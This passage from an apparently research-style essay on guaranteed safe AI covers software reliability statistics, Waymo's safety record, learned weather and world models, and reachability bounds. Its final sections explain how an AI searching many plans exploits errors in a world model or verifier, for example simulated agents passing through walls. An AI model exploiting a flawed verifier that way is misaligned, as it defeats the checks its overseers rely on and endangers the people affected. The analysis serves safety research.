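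One method is to extrapolate from how fast a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. In a cited experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the removal of one bug, 0.26 per cent after three and 0.077 per cent after six. A line through the logarithms of these rates implies that each repair makes the program about four times as reliable. A system that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure rate of about 3 in a million billion inputs, which the line reaches after 23 repairs. But failures would by then be so rare that finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years. The programmers therefore couldn't complete the repairs on which the prediction depends, even if the trend continued over 11 powers of ten.

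The other way is redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, a given pair will fail together about once in 10 billion hours, and at least one of the three pairs will do so about once in 3.3 billion hours. Suppose that two versions actually fail together once in 10 million hours, because some inputs are difficult for every team. Engineers could test the system for 100 years and would probably see no joint failure. If they took this as evidence of independence, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

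Different programmers make related mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Such experiments can disprove independence for fairly unreliable programs, but they can't establish it for extremely reliable ones, because the relevant failures are too rare to observe. Butler and Finelli conclude that society must either accept lower reliability targets or give up measuring extreme reliability by experiment.

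This argument does not apply to some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that the million-year test would take only about 16 months for a system that receives one input a day, if engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second. They doubt that many systems that respond continuously to events would qualify. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, but doesn't expect this to be practical in every case. Ashmore also warns that where measurement is possible, engineers who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

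*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that one part of the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while another part states that it is difficult to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way.

### What prior confidence can add

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered whether using Bayesian statistics to combine test results with other evidence could reduce the testing needed. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that their discussions began with requirements for failure probabilities below one in a billion per hour.

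Suppose an assessor starts out knowing almost nothing about the failure rate and then sees the system run for *t* hours without a failure. Under a standard way of representing ignorance, the probability that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is

*t*/(*t* + *s*)

After a system has run for a year without failure, the chance that it will run for another year without failure is only one half, and the chance that it will run for nine more is one in ten. An assessor who is confident of a billion failure-free hours after a year of testing must therefore have been almost as confident before the test began. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that people can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

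Littlewood, Strigini and others later developed conservative Bayesian methods. The assessor states only the beliefs that they can defend, and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else. For example, proofs and inspections might make an assessor 90 per cent confident that a program has no fault that could cause a failure. The assessor doesn't know how often it would fail if it had one, so let that rate be *r*. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

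(0.9 + 0.1e^(−2*rt*)) / (0.9 + 0.1e^(−*rt*))

The worst possible value of *r* is about 0.72/*t*, at which a fault has roughly an even chance of escaping the test. Even then, the program has a 97 per cent chance of surviving, compared with the 50 per cent that the assessor who started from ignorance would give it.

This is a large gain, but one failure per billion hours is still hard to demonstrate. In the worst case, the expected failure rate after the test is about 0.04/*t*, so the assessor would still need some 40 million hours, or about 4,500 years. Most of the gain comes from the initial 90 per cent, which has to be established separately from the test. The assessor needs a good reason for that figure, just as Oliver and colleagues want a physical reason for trusting an embedded model beyond its data. If the figure comes from formal verification, it also depends on the model and specification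 used in the proof.

### Waymo's miles and the freeway closures

The driverless taxis of the American company Waymo have one of the longest records of any AI system that acts in the physical world. According to Waymo, they had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, adjusted for where its cars drive most. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death.

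The second figure implies about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. With three events instead of none, the 3 in the 3/*n* rule becomes about 7.8, so the cars' true rate is very probably below 0.03 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, even with so few crashes. The record provides less information about rarer events. A kind of disaster that never happened in these 271.3 million miles could still occur as often as about once in 90 million miles.

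A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. But ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the difference varied by city, with Waymo's rate 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception. An average over several cities may therefore poorly predict the result in a new one.

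Waymo also acknowledges that the human figures in its comparison exclude freeways and that none of its cities gets much snow. It says the results don't show whether the cars are "safe enough", which it decides by a separate assessment before each software release.

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in California in November 2025. On 11 November 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) recounts that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame six days earlier. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but kept its cars running on city streets.

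These events caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have appeared in the crash rates. A car that enters a closure and comes out safely adds a few crash-free miles to the record, even though it might have hit a road worker. The regulator treated entering the closures as evidence of danger, without waiting for an injury.

Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and a nationwide pause. Waymo made changes to fix the problem and gradually brought freeway rides back from late July, but the cars continued to enter construction zones. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from the accumulated miles because the software and vehicles keep changing. Butler and Finelli's programmers had the same difficulty because each repair produced a new program that nobody had tested for long.

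The right record would count road closures instead of miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures without a mistake, all with essentially the same software. It could stage many of them on a test track or in simulation, but it would then have to show that the cars respond to staged closures as they do to real ones.

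## Whether learned world models extrapolate as physics-based ones do

Rehearsing road closures in simulation would help Waymo only if the simulator were accurate for closures unlike those in its data. Developers now train neural networks to act as simulators for cars and robots, and guaranteed safe AI would need learned world models wherever nobody can write down the rules. Weather forecasting is the best test of how far to trust such models beyond their data, because learned and physics-based models forecast the same events and forecasters can check both against the actual weather within days.

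A learned weather model is a neural network trained on past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its current state. Most of these networks learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. On ordinary days, the best of them forecast as well as or better than physics-based models and run at least 10,000 times faster.

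### Deleting the strongest storms

Researchers normally can't test a model on a storm stronger than any on record. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) created a similar test by removing strong storms from the 1979 to 2015 training data for FourCastNet, a learned model that forecasts the weather in six-hour steps.

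Researchers made two versions of the same data. From the first, they removed every moment when sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed nearly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, and a quarter of the data in total. From the second, they removed a random quarter but kept the strong storms. They trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

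One of these was Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in one day in 2023. Almost all the forecasts from networks whose training data included strong storms reached Category 5, which in these data means a pressure below 970 hectopascals. The networks whose training data included only weak storms first predicted that Lee would weaken, and forecast a pressure above 980 hectopascals for the full five days. When the researchers started these networks with a storm stronger than any in their training data, the networks predicted that it would weaken towards a strength found in that data.

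Yet the same networks were as accurate as the others on everyday weather, weak storms and the paths of strong storms, so the problem would not have shown up in an average score. All five networks also made the same mistake, so comparing them would not have given the warning that Bengio hopes to get from disagreement between theories.

The networks did better at applying what they had learned in one ocean to another. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only the western Pacific, or only the North Atlantic, from the training data, the networks still predicted pressures well below 970 hPa for many Category 5 storms in that ocean. For 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on everything. The learned model GraphCast also predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, perhaps because similar storms had struck elsewhere.

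Training on storms outside the tropics didn't help any of the networks, although many of those storms had equally low pressure. Those storms get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, whereas a tropical cyclone runs on heat released by condensing water. The networks could therefore apply a familiar process in a new place, but they couldn't predict a strong storm from weak ones. This resembles the distinction Oliver and colleagues draw between a new scenario and a new use of an embedded model.

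Physicists might suspect that the networks failed because they ignored physical laws. Above the layer of air nearest the sea, the winds circling a tropical cyclone approximately obey

*g* · ∂*Z*/∂*r* = *V*²/*r* + *fV*

*V* is the wind speed at a distance *r* from the centre, *Z* is the height at which the air has a given pressure, *g* is gravity, and *f* accounts for the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward pull of the low pressure, and the right side is the outward force on the circling air. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the forecasts broke this balance. But networks trained on all the data broke it about as badly and still predicted the strong storms far better. Sun and colleagues conclude that the lack of strong storms in the training data mattered more than the failure to keep the forces in balance.

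The researchers tested one fairly old model on one kind of extreme, partly because training all 25 networks took the equivalent of about 700 days on a single high-end chip. They expect newer models to share the weakness because those models learn in much the same way, but they don't claim to have shown this.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026, first posted August 2025), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, used real record-breaking weather instead of deleted storms. For each calendar month in each grid square of the world's land, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017, then looked for values beyond these in 2018 and 2020. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can set records in many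 neighbouring squares.

One study compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the most detailed single forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over all days, the learned models were mostly more accurate. In record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate at almost every forecast range, with its largest advantage in forecasts for the next few days. The learned models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit near each place's old maximum, while HRES's errors grew much less.

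Two later studies dispute what this comparison shows. A forecaster who predicts a record every day will look excellent if checked only on record days. Training can also make a learned model look worse than it is. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 34 or 40 degrees. A network trained to minimise squared error will predict 37, which is 3 degrees too low on the hot days, even if it has learned the probabilities correctly. Zhang and colleagues knew about the first problem, so they repeated one comparison on cases where both models had predicted a record, and HRES still did better.

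In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) turned each single forecast into a set of probabilities based on what had happened after similar forecasts. By this measure, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every variable and forecast range they tested. But in a companion study covering 2022, HRES was ahead for the first few days.

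But Biegert and colleagues calculated the probabilities from the same year of weather they used to score the forecasts. If a network predicts 37 degrees whenever the temperature reaches 40, forecasters can learn to read 37 as a warning of 40, but only after they have seen this happen. The comparison therefore measures how much information the forecasts contain, but doesn't show that anyone could have used it before the first such record.

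More direct evidence comes from learned models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's ensemble, a set of 50 physics-based runs from slightly different starting conditions. The table shows how often a 2022 heat record was hotter than every forecast in the set.

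| Forecasting system | Records missed, judged by the Centre's own analysis | Records missed, judged by weather stations |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | 39–45% | 62–63% |
| The same ensemble after statistical correction | 9–16% | – |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 50–52% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 50–52% |

The learned models' probabilities were also more reliable. Three days ahead, 148 records occurred for every 100 expected from the physics-based ensemble's probabilities, compared with about 97 for every 100 expected from WeatherNext 2's.

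These rankings depend partly on which dataset is treated as the truth. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the Centre's analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Measured against ERA5, the learned models lost much of their lead, and the physics-based ensemble did better for some hours of the day. The learned models again did better when measured against weather station observations, on which they had not been directly trained.

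Wessel and colleagues' results conflict less with those of Sun and colleagues than they seem to. A temperature that breaks a local record for January may be ordinary there in April, or in January a few hundred miles to the south, so the networks may have learned from many similar days. Sun and colleagues removed strong storms across the whole tropics from the training data, which left nothing similar to learn from. A learned model can forecast most local records well and still fail on an event unlike anything in its data. Wessel and colleagues say that their results, which cover only heat in a single year, don't rule this out.

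Results on other extremes are mixed. In a talk in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues said that learned models predict cyclone paths better than HRES but cyclone strength worse. The learned models also did worse on the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes a study that tested two learned models on storms from 2020 to 2025 and found important physical limitations.

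### Mixing physics and learning

Researchers can give a network the missing examples by simulating them. Sun and colleagues suggest running a physics-based model many times and concentrating on the runs that seem headed for an extreme. A fast learned model can help pick those runs, as in *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025).

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, start instead from a real storm, Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. By making small changes to its starting conditions, they turn it into a storm that swerves into the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. They suggest using such storms as training data. This would widen a network's range, but its forecasts in the added range would be only as good as the weather model that produced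 the storms.

A hybrid model keeps some physical equations and learns the rest. Zhang and colleagues recommend this approach, but there is little evidence that it helps with unprecedented events. Sun and colleagues warned in 2025 that hybrids such as NeuralGCM need rigorous testing before anyone assumes they help with such events. Wessel and colleagues could not include NeuralGCM in their main comparison because it doesn't predict the temperature near the ground.

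In a sense, the physics-based forecasts are already hybrids. Weather models can't follow every cloud or gust, so they use simplified formulas for them, which Oliver and colleagues would call embedded models. A simple statistical correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, also reduced the number of records missed by the physics-based forecasts in the table to about the learned models' level, but the corrected forecasts predicted too many records. The learned models depend on physics too, because they start each forecast from an estimate of the current weather produced by a physics-based system. The weather results therefore don't show that either physics or fitting to data is enough on its own.

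### Accurate predictions without the right law

A network that learned physical laws from its data might extrapolate as well as a physics-based model. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this in a deliberately simple setting in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained video generators on up to 3 million short animations of coloured balls that rolled at a steady speed, collided or fell. They then gave each network the first three frames of a new video and measured the balls' speed in the frames it generated.

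For rolling balls with speeds and sizes inside the training range, the largest network's error was 0.012, barely above the 0.010 that came from the measuring method. Outside the range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. Training on more videos didn't reduce this error. According to figures in *Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models* (2025), it was 0.378 when the same network was trained on a hundredth as many.

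The mistakes suggest that the networks were copying the nearest training example. After training on fast balls that rolled in both directions, a network shown a slow ball sometimes made it turn round, apparently because a fast ball going the other way was the closest match. After training on red balls and blue squares, a network shown a blue ball turned it into a square. Kang and colleagues saw this in all 1,400 such tests. A network that had seen only very slow and very fast balls tended to shift a medium-speed ball's speed towards one of those two ranges.

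Still, the networks could fill smaller gaps in the training data, and in the collision tests they coped well with missing speeds that were surrounded by included ones. They also learned to combine familiar types of object in new ways. Kang and colleagues made scenes from four of eight types of object, which gives 70 combinations, and kept ten back for testing. People judged 67 per cent of the test videos physically abnormal when the training data contained 6 combinations, but only 10 per cent when it contained 60. The researchers conclude that developers should make training data more varied, not just add more of it.

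The best argument for scale is that widening the training range turns extrapolation into interpolation. But a robot's operating conditions vary in speed, joint position, camera angle, background and much else, so even a huge training set will leave out most combinations.

A network can even predict new cases very accurately without having found the law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving round a sun. Its predictions for solar systems it hadn't seen accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then gave it some further training to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law, which generated the data, is

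*F* = *G* · *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. From five samples of solar systems, the researchers got five different formulas, all nonsensical. Three of them left out distance altogether. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and speeds, the same search recovered Newton's law each time.

The network's success at predicting orbits would therefore have been almost no evidence that it could calculate a force. Choosing a new quantity of interest carries this danger even if the planets are ordinary.

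Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and left the network to discover which bins were next to each other, which it did poorly. Liu and colleagues gave the network ordinary coordinates and added noise during training, so that it learned to tolerate its own small errors. It then fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done. To get from there to Newton, they also had to limit its memory to the last few positions. For short time steps, Newton's laws imply that

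*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a* · Δ*t*²

Here *r* is the planet's position and *a* is its acceleration, which depends only on its current position. Two positions are therefore enough to predict the next one, but only if the network computes the acceleration. A network with a long memory could continue the curve instead, but when the memory was short, the network developed an internal representation of the force.

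The network didn't need the law of gravity built in, but the researchers knew in advance that the recent past was enough to make predictions. Nobody knows whether the recent past is enough to predict a market or a conversation, where something said years ago may matter.

*Programmatic Video Prediction* has a language model write a program to predict how rolling balls move. With only 10 or 100 training videos, this system beat all the video generators on balls outside the training range. A rule such as "distance equals speed times time" works at any speed. But the language model had presumably already read about motion, so the result shows that knowing the law helps, but doesn't show how to discover one.

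### Simulators for robots and cars

Video generators have improved greatly since those experiments, and *A Survey* (2025) describes proposals to use them to simulate the physical world. A world model for a self-driving car predicts the next frames from the driver's actions, and one for a robot predicts them from the control signals. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) says that Google's Veo 3 generates videos of a basketball bouncing downstairs that respect gravity and conserve momentum.

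The training footage probably contains many bouncing balls, so a video model that generates a realistic bounce may not have learned the physics. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) notes that when a generated apple falls, it is hard to tell whether the network has captured the physics or followed the prompt. A later survey, *World Models* (2026), concludes that current video models reproduce patterns that accompany physical behaviour but don't enforce physical laws. Ordinary driving footage contains few crashes, so a simulator trained on it may be least reliable in the situations that matter most for safety.

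Some developers now build physics into their models. *Learning to Generate Rigid Body Interactions with Video Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a video model trained on simulated collisions produces more realistic ones, including in pictures of real scenes. *MotionCore* (2026) goes further by separating the motion from the pictures. It describes each object by ten numbers for its position, velocity, spin and size, calculates the next 20 frames of movement, and passes the result to a video generator. Mass, friction and bounciness affect only the part that handles collisions.

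This resembles the structure that Oliver and colleagues recommend, because engineers can check whether a collision lies within the range they trained that part on. But the mass and friction in the training data come from the simulator's records, and a robot would have to estimate them for objects it had never touched.

### What a learned environment would have to show

*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) argues that safety engineers need a world model that predicts well and also represents its assumptions, its uncertainty, the causes at work and the limits within which it holds. For example, a network may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but an engineer also needs to know how the risk changes if visibility gets worse during a journey, and whether the car can still drive safely. Zou plans to propose "structural causal world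 models" for this purpose, though these could still leave out a cause.

Legal scholars have begun to ask who should check whether learned environments are valid. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* builds on a policy brief from the university's institute for human-centred AI. Rules for AI have mostly covered what a system produces and what it may do. The brief would extend them to the learned environment, because an error there can spread to every system that developers train or certify in it.

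The Stanford framework ties validation to the intended use, as Parker would, rather than to the type of model. Under the framework, whoever deploys a system must first show that the learned environment is valid for that use. They must test a simulation-trained system in the real world before release, and measure how safely it behaves at the edge of the conditions in which the environment has proved reliable. They must also record what the system perceived, inferred and did, and which simulator version they used. The framework includes the questions of where the environment stops being reliable, whether anyone has tested this independently, and who can halt deployment if the evidence is inadequate.

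Nobody has a general method for finding that edge, but developers could copy the experiment with the deleted storms. A company could remove the most complicated road closures from its data, retrain the simulator and see whether it predicts them. Failure would be a clear warning, while success would show that the simulator can extrapolate from simpler closures to the most complicated ones on record. The company would still have to judge whether the simulator could predict closures more complicated than those.

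## Whether guaranteed bounds stay useful and withstand optimisation

If the developer of a self-driving car can't trust a learned simulator to predict what will happen at an unusual road closure, they could instead use a guaranteed bound on what the people and vehicles there might do. The bound would have to be true and tight enough for the car to keep driving. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that this is possible outside closed systems, and would rather developers worked out directly what could go wrong and why. Hatfield-Dodds also argued in 2025 that planning to monitor a system while it runs is an excellent idea, but that anyone who believed the guarantee would have no reason to do it.

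An AI system that searches through millions of plans for one that passes the verifier may find one that passes only because the model is wrong.

### A pedestrian who could walk anywhere

Suppose a world model allows a pedestrian to walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. After one second, the pedestrian can be anywhere within 2 metres of the starting point, an area of about 13 square metres. After ten seconds, the radius is 20 metres and the area is about 1,260 square metres. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 100 metres in that time. If the car may move only when it has a route that avoids every possible pedestrian position for the full ten seconds, anyone who starts within 20 metres of the end of the route can block it. The bound is sound, but it is vacuous because it rules out almost nothing, and on a busy street the car could hardly move.

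Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, warn that these regions can grow until they block the whole drivable area. Their framework therefore verifies only the first part of the car's intended route, followed by a fail-safe manoeuvre such as swerving onto the shoulder. While the car drives the first part, it measures everyone's position again and looks for a new combination of route and manoeuvre. If it can't find one, it carries out the manoeuvre it already has, which the framework has checked against everything the others might do. In two simulated scenarios, the proofs covered four or five seconds and took about 15 milliseconds to compute.

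A short horizon isn't enough by itself. Suppose the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. From 10 metres per second it stops in 2.5 seconds, during which the pedestrian can walk only 5 metres. But someone standing 1.5 metres from the car's path could step into it in three-quarters of a second. To stop in that time, the car could be travelling at no more than 1.25 metres per second, which is slower than the pedestrian.

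Pek and colleagues avoid this partly by assuming that pedestrians accelerate at no more than 0.6 metres per second squared. Someone standing still would then need 2.2 seconds to cover the 1.5 metres, and the car could pass at 8.7 metres per second. This low limit keeps the bound useful but also makes it easier to break, because a person who lunges after a ball can accelerate faster.

The framework also assumes that other road users obey certain traffic rules, and drops the assumption for anyone who visibly breaks one. This protects the car during the rest of the violation, but not necessarily when the violation starts. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) criticises shortening the horizon until the regions become manageable, because this makes the planner brittle. It also points out that replanning depends on new observations, which a car won't get if its sensors fail just after it has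 made a plan.

### Harms that outlast the horizon

Replanning works for the car because it can detect where the pedestrian has gone, and because stopping usually removes the danger. A slow harm may go undetected for years, and stopping its cause may not end the danger. Suppose an AI system runs a factory that releases a chemical into the ground, and the chemical takes 20 years to reach a town's wells. A verifier that checks only one year ahead will approve the release every year. When the chemical appears in the wells, 20 years' worth is already in the ground, and closing the factory won't remove it.

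The verifier could compute bounds 20 years ahead, but they might be as loose as the one on the pedestrian. The designers could instead limit the release itself, which they can measure immediately. This is often better, but it requires knowing which early quantity leads to the harm. A hydrologist could probably identify that quantity for the chemical, but nobody knows the equivalent for an AI's long-term influence on its users.

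### Where engineers have obtained useful bounds

Driving provides the best evidence that sound bounds are not always vacuous in open settings. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) tested a safety layer in critical situations recorded in real urban traffic. The car followed only safe routes, even with a planner that was unaware of other road users. Althoff, one of the researchers, told their university that simulations showed no loss of driving performance (TUM, 2020). But the guarantee is of "legal safety", which means that the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else follows the traffic rules, so it doesn't cover a driver who jumps a red light.

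Tighter bounds usually require more assumptions about how people behave. In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes*, Söderlund, Jiang and colleagues (2023) describe a crossing where the conventional bound on one pedestrian's movement prevents two approaching cars from proceeding. They sort records of past pedestrians by behaviour and calculate the bound only from similar cases. Their proof assumes that the program classifies the behaviour correctly and that the records include the full range of movement for that behaviour.

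*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) instead bases its bounds on how each nearby driver accelerates and brakes. The planner draws an ellipse around the values observed so far and enlarges it whenever the driver does something outside it. In simulations and physical experiments, this made the ride more efficient and comfortable. To keep the worst-case guarantee, the ellipse must include the most extreme accelerations from the start. Because it never shrinks, it would then stay as wide as the conservative bound it was meant to replace. The gain therefore comes from assuming that a gentle driver will stay gentle for the next few seconds, which is an extrapolation from that driver's record.

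The planner can be a language model. In Lin, Illing and Althoff's *SanDRA* (2025), the model ranks possible driving actions, and a verifier checks them in that order against traffic rules and the possible movements of other road users. The car takes the first action that passes, or a fail-safe route if none does. Lin and colleagues stress that the guarantee depends on how accurately the system predicts what other road users will do.

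Bounds on a machine's own motion are easier to calculate, because its engineers know the equations that govern it. In *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate guaranteed limits on a vehicle's movement while it drives. Their method reduced safety violations by over 99 per cent in a racing simulation, and a model racing car using it completed its tests without crashing.

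*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) divides a drone's possible starting conditions into a grid and calculates a region around each planned path that the drone won't leave. Checking these regions against new obstacles takes about 0.12 seconds. The proof assumes known equations for a drone that moves only in a vertical plane, and the grid works best with few variables. With ten divisions per variable, this drone's six variables give a million cells, while the twelve needed for a drone that can move in all directions would give a trillion.

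Work on power systems has so far produced less. An Oxford team funded by ARIA wants AI to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* explains that the lack of safety guarantees has kept industry from adopting learned controllers of this kind. The team's main results are a way of coordinating many devices within the network's limits, and a demonstration that AI data centres could help stabilise the grid's frequency by capping their power use. PSAL Oxford reports no proven safety limit for either. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, its theory teams are defining the mathematical languages in which others will write world models and proofs, so their work provides tools for finding bounds but has not yet produced bounds for a working grid.

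The drivers and pedestrians in these examples are not a closed system, so Hatfield-Dodds's criticism is too broad. But the successful bounds all concern where people and vehicles can get to within a few seconds, not what people will believe or decide.

### Learned models with a measured error

A bound for a learned model also needs a measure of how far the model departs from reality. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) reviews work on world models whose abstraction error can be measured. Each model compresses observations into a simpler set of states, and the abstraction error limits how much the probabilities and rewards in the simpler version can differ from the real ones. For example, if a verifier proves that a robot has at most a 1 per cent chance of colliding in the model, and the abstraction error can add at most 2 percentage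 points, the real chance is at most 3 per cent.

Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates of this error are conservative. These estimates also often assume that the data keep coming from the same distribution or that the AI has explored every possible state. A warehouse robot trained mostly in the main corridor might find a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, even though forklifts it has never seen use that route. The model's error would have been measured in the corridor, so it wouldn't account for the forklifts.

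Delgrange proposes updating the error as the robot works and having the verifier mark the shortcut as uncertified. A related method, safe policy improvement, keeps every model consistent with the data and accepts a new plan only if it is better under all of them. This method needs a lot of data and doesn't yet scale to general problems. Delgrange's proposal is a research agenda, and its immediate effect would be to keep the robot out of the shortcut until someone had collected data there.

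### How a search finds the model's mistakes

A customer who asks to use the metal part at 1,200 degrees normally has reasons unrelated to faults in the simulation, and ordinary validation assumes this. But an AI system that searches for the lightest design that passes will drift towards thin parts at high temperatures, because the simulation leaves out creep and makes them look stronger than they are. This can happen even if the system has no intention of deceiving anyone.

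The effect doesn't require a missing process. Suppose every plan has a true risk of 5 per cent, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A verifier accepts any plan with an estimated risk below 2 per cent.

| Plans searched | Most favourable error, on average (standard deviations) | Estimated risk of the safest-looking plan | Chance that at least one plan passes |
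|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.8% | 74% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0.1% | Practically 100% |

The verifier wrongly accepts about one in 740 plans chosen at random, so a tester might reasonably call it reliable. But an AI that tries a million plans will find about 1,350 that pass, all of them too dangerous.

In practice some plans really are safer than others, so searching helps. If the true risks also vary with a standard deviation of 1 point around 5 per cent, the safest-looking plan among 1,000 will have an estimated risk of about 0.4 per cent and a true risk of about 2.7 per cent. The search nearly halves the risk, but the true risk is more than six times the estimate. Real errors are seldom independent. Similar plans tend to share the same error, so the search has fewer separate chances to find a large one. But a process missing from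 the model, such as creep, can cause errors far larger than a bell curve would suggest.

A sound overapproximation isn't subject to the selection effect because it errs only on the side of caution. However long the AI searches, it can't find a plan whose real danger exceeds a bound that holds for every plan. This is a strong argument for bounds over estimates. But if the bound fails in some rare situation, the AI can steer its search towards that situation. The error rate designers measured in ordinary use then no longer applies, nor does the guarantee they calculated from it.

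### Simulators and learned models that agents have exploited

Robotics researchers have known since at least the 1990s that controllers optimised in simulation exploit differences between simulated and real physics. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of agents that pass through walls in a simulated maze because the learned model wrongly allows it. It also cites a robotaxi that kept driving with a pedestrian trapped beneath it because its model didn't include that possibility. The robotaxi case shows that an omission can cause harm, but not that optimisation found and exploited the omission.

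*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that such faults are hard to avoid. It calls a model exploitable if there are two plans, A and B, such that

*J*_model(A) > *J*_model(B), but *J*_real(A) < *J*_real(B)

where *J* is the total reward expected from a plan. Suppose that some small change to a plan improves its result in the model but worsens it in reality. The plans before and after the change are then such a pair. If no change does this anywhere, the model and reality must rank all the plans in the same order. So, apart from trivial cases, any model that doesn't rank every plan correctly is exploitable once the AI can make small adjustments in every direction. This holds even if the AI considers only plans that are close to the best.

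The theorem covers systems with a finite number of states and actions, and the wrongly ranked plans may differ by a negligible amount. The paper therefore also calculates how large the disagreement can be. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the model and reality can't reverse the order of two plans by more than *ε* each if

*H* < √(*ε*/*δ*)

*H* is roughly the number of steps ahead that count, and *δ* is the model's largest error in the probabilities of what happens next. If *δ* is 0.001, *ε* is 0.1 over a horizon of 10 steps, or 1 per cent of the greatest possible reward. Over 100 steps, *ε* is 10, or 10 per cent. This supports the advice to verify plans over short periods. But *δ* is the largest error under any conditions, including untested ones. A model that is perfect in the tested range and completely wrong outside it has a *δ* of 1, so it is safe only for planning little more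 than one step ahead.

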